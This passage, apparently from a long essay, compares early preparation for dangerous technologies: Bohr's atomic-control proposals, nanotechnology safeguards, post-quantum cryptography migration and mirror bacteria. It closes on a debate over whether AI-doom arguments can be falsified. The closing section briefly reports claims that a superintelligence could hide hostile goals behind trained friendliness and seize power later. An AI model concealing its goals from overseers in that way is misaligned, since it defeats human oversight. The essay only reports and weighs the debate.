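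J. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the Los Alamos laboratory, described Bohr's reasoning in a 1964 lecture (edited by Meade as *J. Robert Oppenheimer*, 2023). Bohr expected the alliance with the Soviet Union to break down after the war and an arms race to follow. He also expected bomb materials to become much easier to produce within ten or twenty years. He thought effective control would require an "open world", in which no country could hide anything that threatened the others. Bohr knew this openness would be very hard for the Soviet government, so he wanted to consult it early, as an ally that had suffered a German invasion, and to offer it a share in the scientific and industrial benefits.

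### Churchill, Roosevelt and the Hyde Park agreement

Bohr met Churchill on 16 May 1944, three weeks before D-Day. Sir Henry Dale, the president of the Royal Society, had warned that Bohr might fail because of his "inarticulate whisper". Aaserud calls the meeting a disaster, and Churchill spent much of it discussing other matters with his scientific adviser, Lord Cherwell. Six days later, Bohr wrote to Churchill that the work had needed less effort than expected and that researchers kept finding easier ways to make the materials. He hinted that this mattered for future competition over the weapon, but he did not mention the Soviet Union.

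His memorandum to Roosevelt, dated 3 July, was more direct. Bohr (1950) quoted it in *Bohr Letter to UN*, his later open letter to the United Nations. Without an agreement on control, he wrote, any temporary advantage "may be outweighed by a perpetual menace to human security". He also argued governments could judge one another's sincerity only by discussing what each would concede. Roosevelt met him on 26 August, seemed to like his ideas and promised to raise them with Churchill.

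Roosevelt and Churchill discussed the matter in September at Hyde Park, Roosevelt's home in New York State, and initialed an aide-mémoire, a short record of their agreement. The American copy had gone missing by the following summer, so Churchill supplied the one printed in *Prime Minister Churchill to the Secretary of War (Stimson)*. That copy is dated 18 September, corrected by hand to the 19th. The U.S. State Department's *Editorial Note* supports the later date, citing Admiral William Leahy's account of the visit.

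The aide-mémoire rejected a suggestion "that the world should be informed" about the project, but Bohr had not suggested that. According to Oppenheimer, he wanted someone with Roosevelt's authority to talk privately to Stalin. The leaders also ordered inquiries to make sure Bohr leaked nothing to the Russians. They were suspicious partly because the physicist Peter Kapitza had invited him to Moscow, although Bohr had declined in a letter he drafted with British intelligence. Churchill told Cherwell that Bohr was "very near the edge of mortal crimes".

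Secrecy also kept possible allies from learning what Bohr had proposed. Three days after the agreement, Vannevar Bush, who ran American wartime science, attended a White House meeting about Bohr. *Bush's Memo of Conference* (1944) records his impression that Bohr wanted to disclose the bomb at once, use it to threaten Germany and let Britain and America keep the peace afterward. This was almost the opposite of Bohr's plan. Bush feared that working too closely with Britain alone would damage relations with Russia, but he did not say so with Cherwell in the room.

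### Why the offer had to come first

Bohr set out his argument about timing most clearly in a second memorandum, dated 24 March 1945. He wrote that governments could begin by asking what each would do if the known possibilities of atomic physics became real, without discussing how to build a bomb. The Soviet leaders would then have time to think about the consequences of refusing. If the Americans waited until their preparations were far advanced, the same proposal might have "the appearance of an attempt at coercion", which no great nation would accept.

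A calculation with invented figures shows how timing could affect trust. Suppose Stalin thinks there is a 50% chance that the Americans sincerely want to share control. Sincere Americans would make the offer whether or not the bomb had been tested. Insincere ones would make it before the test only 20% of the time, because they might have to give up an advantage they had not yet used. After the test they would make it 80% of the time, since they could keep their bombs while the talks dragged on. An early offer should then raise Stalin's estimate from 50% to 83%, but a late one only to 56%. The difference disappears if an insincere government would lose nothing by offering early.

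It was already too late to have a complete system of control ready before the test. The much weaker International Atomic Energy Agency later took three years and eight months from proposal to founding. At that pace, a body ready by July 1945 would have had to be proposed in November 1941, before the United States entered the war.

Bohr was asking only for talks to begin, so the offer of talks and the control system had separate deadlines. By his reasoning, the offer would be credible only if it came before the bomb, which was ready about a year after his July memorandum. The control system had to work before a second country had the bomb, which turned out to be five years after the memorandum. The chance to prevent a harm can therefore pass long before the harm arrives. MacAskill and Moorhouse similarly argue for sharing power before anyone knows who will win, though by 1944 the leaders in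 the atomic race could already guess that they were winning.

After Hiroshima, almost everyone accepted that the weapon was real, and the Soviet Union did not test its own for another four years. In principle, that was enough time to set up an agency. The case therefore supports early action mainly because trust was running out, and much less because organizations take a long time to build.

### From the Franck Report to the United Nations

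In June 1945 seven scientists at the Manhattan Project's Chicago laboratory applied similar reasoning to how the world would first learn of the bomb. In *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes et al., 1945), they argued that a country that secretly built such a weapon and suddenly used it would struggle to convince others that it wanted the weapon abolished. They proposed showing it to representatives of the United Nations in a desert or on a barren island. They added that anyone who thought control impossible should also want to delay using the bomb, because the first use would start the arms race and cut short America's head start. They estimated that other countries might overcome that head start in three or four years, and the Soviet Union took four.

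Four senior physicists, including Oppenheimer, disagreed, telling the government in the *Science Panel's Report to the Interim Committee* that they could propose no demonstration likely to end the war. But they recommended talking to America's allies about the future before using the bomb. At the Potsdam conference in July, President Harry Truman told Stalin only that the United States had a powerful new weapon.

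Detailed plans for control followed in 1946. Under Secretary of State Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal, who had run a large public power agency, oversaw the first, which Oppenheimer helped write. The financier Bernard Baruch then toughened it and presented it to the new UN Atomic Energy Commission on 14 June. Andrei Gromyko gave the Soviet reply five days later. The table draws on *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021).

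| | Acheson-Lilienthal Report | Baruch Plan | Gromyko Plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uranium mining and refining | An international authority owns and runs it | Mostly private companies, with international licenses or inspection | Remains in national hands |
| When America gives up its bombs | At the end of a series of stages | At the end, after a survey of Soviet resources | Within three months of the treaty taking effect |
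| If a country cheats | Plants spread across countries leave no one with a great advantage | Swift punishment, with no Security Council veto | Punishment under national laws, with the veto intact |

Each side wanted the other to take the first serious risk. Under the American plan, the Soviet Union would have had to reveal its uranium and laboratories while America kept making bombs. Gromyko's plan would have disarmed America before anyone could be sure that the Soviet Union was not building a bomb. The failure supports Bohr in this respect, because America had no stockpile to surrender in 1944, so the two sides could at least have avoided this quarrel about the order of steps.

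On 30 December the commission approved a report based on Baruch's plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, according to a newspaper story in Columbia Journalism School's *1946*. Zaidi and Dafoe place this vote in the Security Council, where the Soviet Union could still have blocked the plan. Time's *Atomic Age* reported that, despite the vote, Britain, Canada and the Netherlands disliked America's inflexibility, and that only Australia and Brazil had supported Baruch's demand for an immediate showdown.

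Bohr kept trying, and in 1948 he suggested to Secretary of State George Marshall that the United States offer openness to any country that would return it. He made his case publicly in the open letter to the United Nations on 9 June 1950. By then the Soviet Union had tested an atomic bomb and Truman had decided to develop the hydrogen bomb. The Korean War began sixteen days after the letter.

### Whether an early approach could have worked

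Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure of control "overdetermined", meaning that any one of several causes would have been enough. They report that historians think Stalin was unlikely to accept any form of international control. He opposed foreign inspectors and saw scientific exchange as a way to extract American secrets. Any inspection thorough enough to reassure the US government would probably have seemed to the Soviet government like a threat to the regime. Gromyko said forty years later that Stalin "would not have given up the creation of his own atomic bomb".

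Much of this evidence comes from after Hiroshima, when Bohr's opportunity had passed. The 1946 talks tested a late offer, so their failure is weaker evidence about how an early one would have fared. But Stalin distrusted foreigners long before the bomb existed, and inspection would have posed the same problem in 1944.

Historians sympathetic to Bohr tend to stress that Roosevelt had a choice. Martin Sherwin argued in *A World Destroyed* (1975) that the president deliberately kept the bomb secret because he wanted it as a diplomatic advantage over the Soviet Union. If so, we don't know how Stalin would have responded, because he was never asked. Vladislav Zubok, whom Zaidi and Dafoe cite, speculates that Stalin's successors might have been more accommodating if he had died in the fall of 1945, so agreement may have been possible in principle, but only with a different Soviet leader.

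Participants also disagreed, and some had mixed or changing views. Stimson recognized early that relations with Russia were the central problem. At Potsdam he decided that no control organization could work if it depended on an autocratic state, according to a history published by OSTI, the US Department of Energy's scientific information office, but two months later he urged the cabinet to approach the Soviet Union openly. Oppenheimer knew of nothing in Stalin's behavior that offered "any shred of hope", but he thought that following Bohr's advice would at least have cured Americans of their delusions about secrecy.

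In any case, Soviet spies had already revealed the project. The Soviet Union set up a bomb laboratory in early 1943, partly in response to stolen British reports. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist in the British team who was passing secrets to Soviet intelligence, moved to Los Alamos in August 1944, the same month Bohr met Roosevelt. Soviet spying continued while Roosevelt and Churchill were ordering inquiries into Bohr, who was not the source of the leak.

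Soviet espionage weakens Bohr's argument in one way, because Stalin would have learned little from a disclosure and might not have been grateful for it. But the spying also let him see that his allies were hiding the bomb from him, so their silence was already reducing his trust in them. And if he already knew the main secret, telling him would have given little away. American officials had begun to discover the spying in 1943, so they had some reason to see this at the time.

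The approach would still have carried risks. Zaidi and Dafoe note that negotiations could have exposed the secret Western effort to buy up the world's best uranium or slowed the American program. Stalin could also have exploited any scientific contact. In a November 1945 letter published by the Wilson Center (1945), Stalin's security chief, Lavrenty Beria, reported sending agents to question Bohr in Copenhagen while pretending to look for stolen laboratory equipment.

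On this evidence, an early approach would probably not have led to international control. A limited conversation of the kind Bohr described in March 1945 could still have been worth trying, because it could have been held without revealing technical details and the alternative was the arms race he had correctly predicted.

### Szilard's secrecy campaign

The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard, who helped write the Franck Report, had begun preparing for the bomb much earlier and at first tried to keep the science secret. Katja Grace studied his efforts for MIRI. MIRI's *New report* (2015) summarizes her conclusions and notes that nobody had independently checked them.

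Szilard secretly patented the nuclear chain reaction in 1934, eleven years before the first bomb. Grace could not tell whether he meant to hide the idea or to interest the military in it, but the patent did neither. Szilard had more success persuading physicists not to publish sensitive results. Many findings stayed out of print until the French physicist Frédéric Joliot-Curie refused to withhold a paper on the neutrons that fission releases. Grace concludes that this paper led several powers to start weapons programs. Literary Hub's *Inside the International Race to Invent the Atomic Bomb* reports that German scientists formed their "Uranium Club" on 29 April 1939, a week after the paper appeared, although the club at first had little government support.

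Grace judges that Szilard probably slowed the German project on balance, but that this may not have mattered because Germany fell far behind for other reasons. Szilard and Albert Einstein alerted Roosevelt to the possibility of a bomb in 1939. Roosevelt set up a committee, but it does not appear to have caused the American program to speed up later.

The campaign is a mixed precedent for early action. Scientists gave up little by joining, and they could publish their results later if the danger proved unreal. But the campaign needed every leading laboratory to cooperate, and one refusal largely ended it. Its purpose also became outdated. Secrecy made sense against Germany in 1939, but in a 1945 report Szilard and his co-signers said it could protect America for only a few years. By then it was also damaging trust with the Soviet Union. People who prepare early may have to reverse their policies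 when the danger changes.

### What carries over to AI

Zaidi and Dafoe studied these years for lessons about AI. They find that governments may seriously consider radical plans when a technology is spectacular and international politics is in crisis, but that support for such plans can be shallow. Technical experts can shape policy if they are politically skilled, which Bohr was not. Better-organized policymaking would probably not have saved international control, because the conflicts of interest were too great. They also warn that this is a single case, so they place more weight on how people reasoned and negotiated than on the final outcome.

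Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026), a blog post about superintelligence, suggests that partial, targeted enforcement may be far more feasible than giving one body a monopoly over a dangerous technology. The history of atomic control fits this view. Governments rejected a plan for an international body to own dangerous atomic plants in 1946, but founded a weaker inspection agency in 1957.

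The bomb differs from AI most in how much was known beforehand. By 1944 physicists understood how a chain reaction would release energy, and by March 1945 production schedules largely determined when the bombs would be ready. Nobody can give a similar date for a dangerous AI capability or explain in comparable detail how it would cause a catastrophe. Zaidi and Dafoe wrote in 2021 that the accident risks of AI were subtle and could seem far-fetched. The incidents of 2026 have made those risks more concrete, but nothing has happened that would persuade people as Hiroshima did.

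Bohr's proposal was secret, so only a handful of people could discuss it, and some of them misunderstood it, whereas anyone can argue about AI policy in public. But AI agreements may be harder to check than nuclear ones. Zaidi and Dafoe point out that countries can detect nuclear tests from outside and control the supply of nuclear materials with fairly little disruption to industry, while AI is already in use throughout the economy. They also observe that extra nuclear weapons add little once a country can survive an attack and retaliate, but that there is no obvious point at which more AI stops being useful. A country leading in AI may therefore be even less willing to give up its advantage than one leading in nuclear weapons.

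It also helped Bohr that governments ran the bomb project. Under an agreement signed at Quebec in August 1943, Roosevelt needed Churchill's consent to tell Stalin about the bomb, but the two leaders did not have to win over any company first. Private companies build the leading AI systems, so a president who wanted to offer a rival shared control of AI would first need the power to make those companies comply.

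## Preparing for capabilities that had not arrived: nanotechnology and quantum codebreaking

The atomic bomb was ready about a year after Bohr's memorandum to Roosevelt, but people who prepared for other technologies have waited decades for them to arrive. In 1986 an American engineer warned of molecular machines that could copy themselves without limit. Nobody has built one, so the safety rules for molecular machines have never had anything to apply to. In 2016 the US government began choosing replacements for much of the world's encryption because a large quantum computer could break it. Nobody has announced a quantum computer large enough to do so, but in December 2026 the new encryption turned out to protect against a different danger, one that few people had in mind when the work began.

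### The self-replicating assembler

In *Engines of Creation* (1986), K. Eric Drexler described the assembler, a molecular machine that would build objects by holding reactive molecules in the right position to bond. With raw materials, energy and instructions, it could make almost any stable structure, including a copy of itself. Drexler imagined a replicator that takes a thousand seconds to make one copy. After ten hours and 36 doublings, there would be about 69 billion of them. He calculated that they would outweigh the Earth in less than two days if they did not run out of materials first. He feared that replicators able to feed on living matter might destroy the biosphere, a danger that became known as "gray goo".

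Drexler wanted assemblers for their expected benefits, including cheap goods and the repair of human cells. But he thought events could move very fast after the first working replicator, so people should work out the safeguards beforehand. He and Christine Peterson founded the Foresight Institute in 1986 to help society prepare.

The idea reached a much wider public in April 2000, when Bill Joy, chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, published *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us* in Wired. He thought the breakthrough needed to build assemblers was quite likely within 20 years. He reasoned that a machine or organism that copies itself can turn one accident into a catastrophe, whereas a bomb explodes only once, and that a small group might need only knowledge to make one that does. He proposed "relinquishment", by which scientists would give up certain lines of research. John Seely Brown and Paul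 Duguid replied that Joy had considered technology apart from the institutions and public opinion that shape it. They pointed out that genetically modified food had also looked unstoppable until consumers turned against it.

The Foresight Institute chose safety rules over relinquishment. In June 2000, after a workshop the year before, it published guidelines partly inspired by the rules biologists adopted for recombinant DNA in the 1970s. The central rule was that no artificial replicator should be able to copy itself in a natural, uncontrolled environment. Designers could ensure this by making replicators depend on a fuel or component that doesn't occur in nature, or on instructions broadcast from outside. The guidelines also discouraged designs that could evolve. They were voluntary, and they could not be tested because no artificial replicator existed yet.

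### Drexler against Smalley

Richard Smalley, who shared a Nobel Prize in chemistry for discovering a new form of carbon, thought such machines were impossible. In a 2001 article he gave two reasons, which he called "fat fingers" and "sticky fingers". A chemical reaction involves several atoms in a tiny space, and a robot's fingers, themselves made of atoms, would be too thick to control them all. The atoms would also stick to the fingers. He added that a single machine placing a billion atoms a second would need 19 million years to make an ounce of material, so the scheme would be useless without self-replication.

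The two men debated this in *Chemical & Engineering News* in December 2003. Drexler answered that his designs had no such fingers. They would hold reactive molecules, not single atoms, and press them together in a planned order. He pointed to ribosomes, which build proteins in living cells from genetic instructions, as proof that molecular machines can manufacture things. Smalley replied that ribosomes and enzymes work in water and make only the materials of biology. He asked what chemistry would guide the reactions if Drexler's machines worked without water. Drexler said that mechanical positioning would guide them. Smalley ended by accusing him of frightening children with stories of monsters.

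Smalley had refuted a design that Drexler did not propose, and Drexler had no experiment showing that his own design would work. Drexler had also begun to abandon the free-roaming replicators that had frightened people. In *Safe Exponential Manufacturing* (2004), he and Chris Phoenix argued that molecular factories would not need them. A factory could be fixed in place, like a printer, and a runaway replicator would require deliberate and difficult engineering. As LeCun's turbojet objection would predict, the danger that the Foresight guidelines had mainly addressed no longer came from the design that nanotechnology's best-known advocate expected people to build.

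### What governments examined and paid for

Britain's Royal Society and Royal Academy of Engineering reviewed the whole field of nanotechnology in July 2004, at the government's request. They found no evidence in the scientific literature that self-replicating nanomachines were possible, and no interest in building them among mainstream scientists or companies. They were much more concerned about nanoparticles, which manufacturers were already putting into sunscreen. A substance can be more toxic as nanoparticles than in larger pieces, so the academies wanted regulators to assess the two forms separately.

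The US National Research Council was less dismissive of molecular manufacturing. Its 2006 report *A Matter of Size* found that theorists could calculate how such systems might perform, but that nobody could reliably predict the attainable speeds, error rates or chemical reactions. It recommended experiments to test the theory. That was a sensible response to a dispute between two theorists, and a small program of experiments would have cost far less than building defenses.

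Congress had asked for the study in a 2003 law that authorized $3.7 billion over four years for nanotechnology research. The law also required officials to consider the ethics of self-replicating machines and of artificial intelligence "which exceeds human capacity". The federal nanotechnology program has since spent more than $40 billion, almost all of it on materials, electronics and medicine. No government has restricted assemblers. Legislatures instead passed rules on nanoparticles, such as a 2009 European Union law that requires labels on cosmetics containing them.

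No one has built a general-purpose assembler, six years after Joy's twenty-year forecast expired. Chemists have built simple molecular motors and can fold DNA into chosen shapes, and biologists design new proteins, which Drexler had proposed in 1981 as a first step. The preparation cost little and did little direct harm. But Drexler thought the publicity had done damage, because respectable scientists avoided molecular manufacturing so that they wouldn't be associated with gray goo. If he is right, warning about assemblers discouraged the research that could have shown whether they were possible.

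### Preparing without predicting

In 2005 the National Science Foundation gave $6.2 million for a center at Arizona State University to study nanotechnology in society. Its director, the political scientist David Guston, developed a useful theory of how to prepare, which he called anticipatory governance. He meant a capacity, spread widely through society, to manage new technologies while people still can. It does not rely on predicting which technology will come.

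Guston's approach has three parts. Foresight means thinking through several plausible futures without committing to one. Engagement means involving the public before companies and governments have made the main decisions. In 2008 the center helped run a forum in which 74 people in six places across the United States studied human enhancement for a month and wrote recommendations. Integration means placing social scientists in laboratories, where they question researchers about their choices as the work proceeds.

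A capacity of this kind remains useful if the forecast is wrong, while a rule for one type of machine may not. But it is hard to tell whether the capacity exists until an emergency tests it. The Global Health Security Index had this problem when it ranked the United States first for pandemic preparedness.

Alfred Nordmann, a German philosopher, thought that much of the ethical debate about nanotechnology should not be taking place. In *If and Then* (2007), he criticized arguments that begin with a speculative "if" and end with an urgent "then". For example, someone might write that if brain implants can one day control thoughts, then people must decide now who may use them. Readers then worry about the implants before anyone has shown that they are possible. Nordmann considered ethical concern scarce, and he thought these arguments wasted it on imagined problems when actual ones needed it.

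People who start from "if someone builds assemblers" can overstate the danger by forgetting that this may never happen. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 30% chance that assemblers are possible, a 30% chance that someone then builds them within fifty years, and a 10% chance that they then escape control. The chance of all three is 0.9%, so planning for the 10% overstates the danger about elevenfold.

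Rebecca Roache, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, replied in *Ethics, Speculation, and Values* (2008) that avoiding speculative scenarios would leave science without ethical guidance as it moved into new areas. She argued that it would also rule out some of the most important work in ethics, because an issue can matter greatly without being current. She proposed that people direct their concern to where it would protect or produce the most value, which may or may not include remote possibilities.

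Applying Roache's test requires keeping track of the probabilities, so Nordmann's warning still matters. A 0.9% chance of losing the biosphere could easily justify the experiments that the National Research Council wanted, but it would be a poor reason to close down a field. Likewise, a proponent who moves from "if dangerous AI is coming" to "then we must start now" still has to show that the danger is likely enough.

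### Mosca's inequality

In quantum codebreaking, by contrast, people agreed early on what the dangerous computer would be able to do. Much of the internet relies on public-key cryptography, which lets two computers that have never communicated before agree on a secret key over an open line. Its security depends on problems that ordinary computers cannot solve in a reasonable time, such as factoring very large numbers. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor published a method for solving these problems quickly on a large quantum computer. After that, the main uncertainty was when, or whether, anyone would build one.

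Mosca (2015), in *Cybersecurity in an era with quantum computers*, estimated a one-in-seven chance that someone would break RSA-2048, a widely used form of encryption, by 2026, and an even chance by 2031. He is best known for a rule about when to begin replacing it, which *Cost of Delay for Post-Quantum Migration* (2026) restates. Let X be the number of years that data must stay secret, Y the years that migration to new encryption will take, and Z the years until a quantum computer can break the old encryption. An organization is in trouble if

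X + Y > Z

Spies can record encrypted messages now and decrypt them once a quantum computer can break the encryption. An organization therefore has to count the years its messages must stay secret (X) as well as the years it needs to replace its encryption (Y). If it starts today, it will send its last message under the old encryption in Y years, and that message must stay secret for X more years. If the quantum computer arrives within X + Y years, spies could read that message while it still needs to be secret.

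Suppose the computer arrives in 2041, fifteen years from now. The table uses secrecy periods from *A Scenario-Based Evaluation of CRQC+AI Vulnerability Spectrum for TLS 1.3 Cryptographic Dependencies* (2026) and an assumed migration time of five years for government files.

| Data | Years secret (X) | Years to migrate (Y) | Latest safe start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment card records | 5 | 2 | 2034 |
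| US classified files, 25-year tier | 25 | 5 | 2011 |
| US classified files, 75-year tier | 75 | 5 | 1961 |

A payment company can wait eight years before it starts migrating, but a government whose files must stay secret for 25 years needed to start fifteen years ago. If it starts today, it will protect only the files it sends after migrating. For files that must stay secret for 75 years, it could never have started in time, because the deadline passed before anyone had published a public-key system in the 1970s.

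In the terms of the lead-time argument, Y is the lead time, and X moves the harm earlier, from the computer's arrival to the moment a spy records the message. *Cost of Delay for Post-Quantum Migration* cites the observation that delay loses value when someone is intercepting the data, whereas economists usually credit delay with keeping options open. A government also could not count on much warning, since a rival with a working codebreaking computer would have good reason to hide it.

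The inequality treats Z as known. *GAUGE* (2026) allows for uncertainty by treating migration as an optimal-stopping problem, in which an organization waits to migrate until the probability that a quantum computer has arrived crosses a threshold. Any official deadline therefore implies a judgment about that probability. *GAUGE* finds that a 2035 deadline is defensible for short-lived data but does not adequately protect long-lived data.

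Skeptics about quantum computers can sometimes use the same arithmetic to argue for patience. *Quantum Horizon* (2026) estimates that if Bitcoin and Ethereum began migrating in 2026, they would finish between 2029 and 2031, well before a codebreaking quantum computer would arrive even on an optimistic forecast of 2035. In its simulations, the two blockchains were at risk only if governance disputes delayed the start until about 2033.

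### Eight years of choosing standards

In 2015, organizations had no agreed quantum-resistant methods to migrate to. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) organized a public competition for "post-quantum" cryptographic methods, which run on ordinary computers but should resist attacks from quantum ones.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| December 2016 | NIST asks for proposals |
| November 2017 | Researchers have submitted 82 |
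| January 2019 | NIST keeps 26 |
| July 2020 | NIST names 7 finalists and 8 alternates |
| July 2022 | NIST selects 4 |
| August 2023 | NIST publishes drafts of three standards |
| August 2024 | NIST publishes the final versions |

Cryptographers spent much of that time trying to break the candidates. In February 2022 Ward Beullens showed that an attacker could break the smallest version of Rainbow, a finalist, in a weekend on a laptop. That summer Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru broke SIKE, which NIST was still considering, in about an hour on a single processor core. Both methods had survived years of study. If governments had rushed to adopt either one to guard against future quantum computers, they would have replaced their existing cryptography with something a laptop could break.

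Migration is also slow. The Global Risk Institute's *Quantum Computing* notes that a company can remove malware or patch a bug once it finds it, but cryptography is a building block that takes many years to replace. The internet's earlier change from the IPv4 addressing system to IPv6 took more than 20 years, according to *On the Formalization of Cryptographic Migration* (2024). The White House estimated in 2024 that migrating the government's priority systems, excluding national security systems, would cost about $7.1 billion by 2035.

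Coker (2026) reports in *NIST Publishes Guidance to Meet Federal Post-Quantum Deadlines* that a June 2026 executive order requires agencies to change how their most important systems exchange keys by the end of 2030, and how they sign data by the end of 2031. The key exchange deadline comes first because a spy can record encrypted traffic now and decrypt it once a capable quantum computer exists, whereas a forged signature does harm only after the forger has such a computer. The 2031 deadline falls fifteen years after NIST's call for proposals, a longer lead time than the EU AI Act's.

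### The discoveries of December 2026

On 2 December 2026 the National Security Agency (NSA) urged operators of America's most sensitive networks to speed up the move to quantum-resistant encryption. It said that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in use, in a notice quoted at length in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026). The NSA and two other agencies added that there was no "immediate and widespread threat" (Otto, 2026, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*). Eight technology companies, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, backed the call the same day in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026).

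Three days later, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that they had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the mathematics and have always been there. They don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards, which rely on different mathematics. The companies named no algorithms and withheld their methods.

So the migration that governments had justified as a defense against quantum computers also protects against AI. Matthew Prince, head of the internet company Cloudflare, suggested that "post-AI" might be a better name for the new standards. If NIST had waited for this evidence and then taken just as long, the standards would have been ready in August 2034. AI might have sped up the work, but people would still have needed time to trust the results.

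The announcement also shows how much a lead time can shrink once the slow, sequential part is over. Anthropic and OpenAI had expected to finish their own migration several years from now, but were able to move the date to the first half of 2027 because the standards already existed.

*UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), confirmed the discovery was new and valid. In his view, it means organizations can't excuse delay by saying quantum computers "may never turn up". Someone could be right to doubt quantum computers and still have been wrong to put off the migration. Whitehouse also said that post-quantum encryption already protected about 70% of British internet traffic.

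This was partly luck. In the same week, Anthropic published a separate attack on the mathematics of lattices, the grids of points in many dimensions that underlie two of the three NIST standards. The Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) found the attack far from practical because it needs a large quantum computer and far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ operations, many more than the best earlier attacks. But the group expected researchers to improve it, and Otto quotes Anthropic as "somewhat less confident" in the two standards over the long run. If AI had found a practical flaw in lattices rather than the older methods, organizations that had migrated early might have been worse off.

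The Cryptography Incident Review Group still recommended continuing the migration. It advised using hybrids, which combine methods based on different mathematics so that an attacker has to break both. It also advised designing systems so that engineers can replace any method quickly, which specialists call cryptographic agility. The NCSC's *Cryptographic agility* (2026) treats this as part of the migration. An organization that knows where it uses cryptography and can replace it is better prepared when a method fails.

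### Blinding lasers and mirror bacteria

In October 1995 governments adopted a protocol banning laser weapons designed to blind people permanently, before any army had used them widely. Sweden and Switzerland had raised the issue in 1986, and the Red Cross then brought together doctors, lawyers and weapons experts. By 1995 the US Army was planning to buy portable lasers that could damage eyes, and a Chinese company was offering one for sale. The protocol entered into force in July 1998, twelve years after the issue first came up.

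The ban was easier to accept because it was narrow and took little from armies. They could still use lasers to measure distance, guide bombs and disable sensors, and the protocol does not cover blindness that these uses cause incidentally. Officers also did not want their own pilots blinded. It is hard to know how much blindness the ban prevented, since armies may have had little use for blinding lasers anyway.

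In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* about mirror bacteria, which nobody could yet make. Many of the molecules of life can exist in left- and right-handed forms, like gloves, but living things use only one form of each. A mirror bacterium would have all of these molecules reversed. Immune systems recognize many microbes by the shape of their molecules, so they might fail to detect it, and the viruses and predators that limit ordinary bacteria might be unable to attack it. The scientists argued that it could still find enough food, because some nutrients have no handedness and engineers could equip it to digest nutrients of the opposite handedness.

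The signatories thought mirror bacteria were at least ten years away. They recommended that nobody try to create the bacteria, and that funders not pay for attempts, unless new evidence showed that the bacteria would be safe. Some of the signatories had been working toward mirror cells, and one of them, Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota, gave that work up. The group wanted research on mirror molecules to continue, because the molecules cannot reproduce and may make long-lasting drugs.

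This warning resembles Joy's call for relinquishment but is better founded. We know a mirror-image cell could live and reproduce because ordinary bacteria do, and the laws of chemistry are almost exactly the same for mirror-image molecules. The dispute is about how much harm the organism would do. Nobody can yet say whether the warning prevented anything, but if it was mistaken, it will mostly have held back one narrow line of research.

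### What separated useful from useless preparation

Neither assemblers nor codebreaking quantum computers have arrived, so arrival does not explain the difference. How well people understood the danger explains more of it. Cryptographers knew from Shor's method exactly which systems would fail, so they could look for replacements that avoided the flaw. The Foresight Institute had to guess how an assembler would work, and its guidelines lost much of their purpose when the expected design changed.

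Cryptographers could also find out early whether their preparations worked. The attacks on Rainbow and SIKE needed no quantum computer, and each failure improved the final choice of algorithms. Nobody could test nanotechnology safety rules this way, because the machines they covered did not exist. In AI safety, the preference-learning method of 2017 could likewise be tested on existing systems, while MIRI's theorems about idealized agents could not.

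The best preparations also had uses beyond the danger that prompted them. An inventory of a company's encryption is useful whenever a code is broken, and the academies' work on nanoparticles dealt with products already on sale. The forecast matters much less when a measure would be worth taking even if the feared capability never arrived. Policymakers call such measures no-regret. The laser ban and the mirror-life warning have fewer side benefits, but both leave most useful work unrestricted.

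These few cases were chosen with hindsight, and none closely matches AI. Defending software against AI hackers looks most like the encryption case, since engineers know what an intrusion is and can test their defenses today. Loss of control used to look more like the assembler in 2000, when researchers had no capable systems to examine. Researchers now have such systems and can try to break a safeguard before relying on it, as NIST's competitors did with encryption methods. But those competitors attacked the same methods that people would later use, while AI researchers have to test safeguards on today's models and hope the results hold for stronger ones.

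## Whether the argument can be proved wrong

Forty years after Drexler warned about assemblers, someone who still fears them can say they are just late. Critics think people who warn about AI have an even better excuse, because no outcome would count against them. If a catastrophe happens, they were right to call for preparation, and if none happens, they can say that it is still to come or that the preparation prevented it.

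### The charge and the replies

In *Why AI Will Save the World* (June 2023), Marc Andreessen, a co-founder of the venture capital firm a16z, called the fear that AI will kill everyone non-scientific and asked, "What is the testable hypothesis? What would falsify the hypothesis?" He also asked how anyone would know that a danger zone was near. But he named no behavior by an AI system that would change his own view that AI has no goals because it is no more alive than a toaster.

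Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) make the charge more carefully in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. They founded Mechanize, a company that works on automating jobs, and they expect very powerful AI but doubt that it will be disastrous. They criticize *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), in which Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that a superintelligence built with present methods would acquire alien goals and kill everyone. Barnett and his co-authors want predictions about the weaker systems that already exist, not an example of a hostile superintelligence, and they call a theory that makes no such predictions "functionally unfalsifiable".

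Yudkowsky and Soares hold that a chatbot's friendliness is poor evidence about its goals, because developers train it to seem friendly. Barnett and colleagues answer that the same reasoning could make any coworker who brings in homemade cookies a murder suspect. They add that Yudkowsky and Soares did not predict how easily developers would make language models helpful but later said their theory had always allowed for it.

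S.K. replies passage by passage in *Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom*. S.K. writes that no existing model could survive without people or seize power, so a model with hostile goals would gain nothing by acting on them yet. This may be true, but it concedes part of the complaint, because good behavior today would then be only weak evidence against hostile goals. S.K. also offers some positive evidence of alien drives, such as GPT-4o's unexplained fascination with spirals.

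Other defenders say that an outcome can be easier to predict than the steps toward it. An amateur playing a strong chess program can't guess its moves, but she knows she will lose. However, she knows this from the program's record against other people, and superintelligence has no such record. In the comments on a repost of Barnett and colleagues' essay, one reader argued that logical arguments are evidence too, because some dangerous behaviors may not appear until systems are very capable. That is a good reason to take the theory seriously, but hardly enough to justify near certainty.

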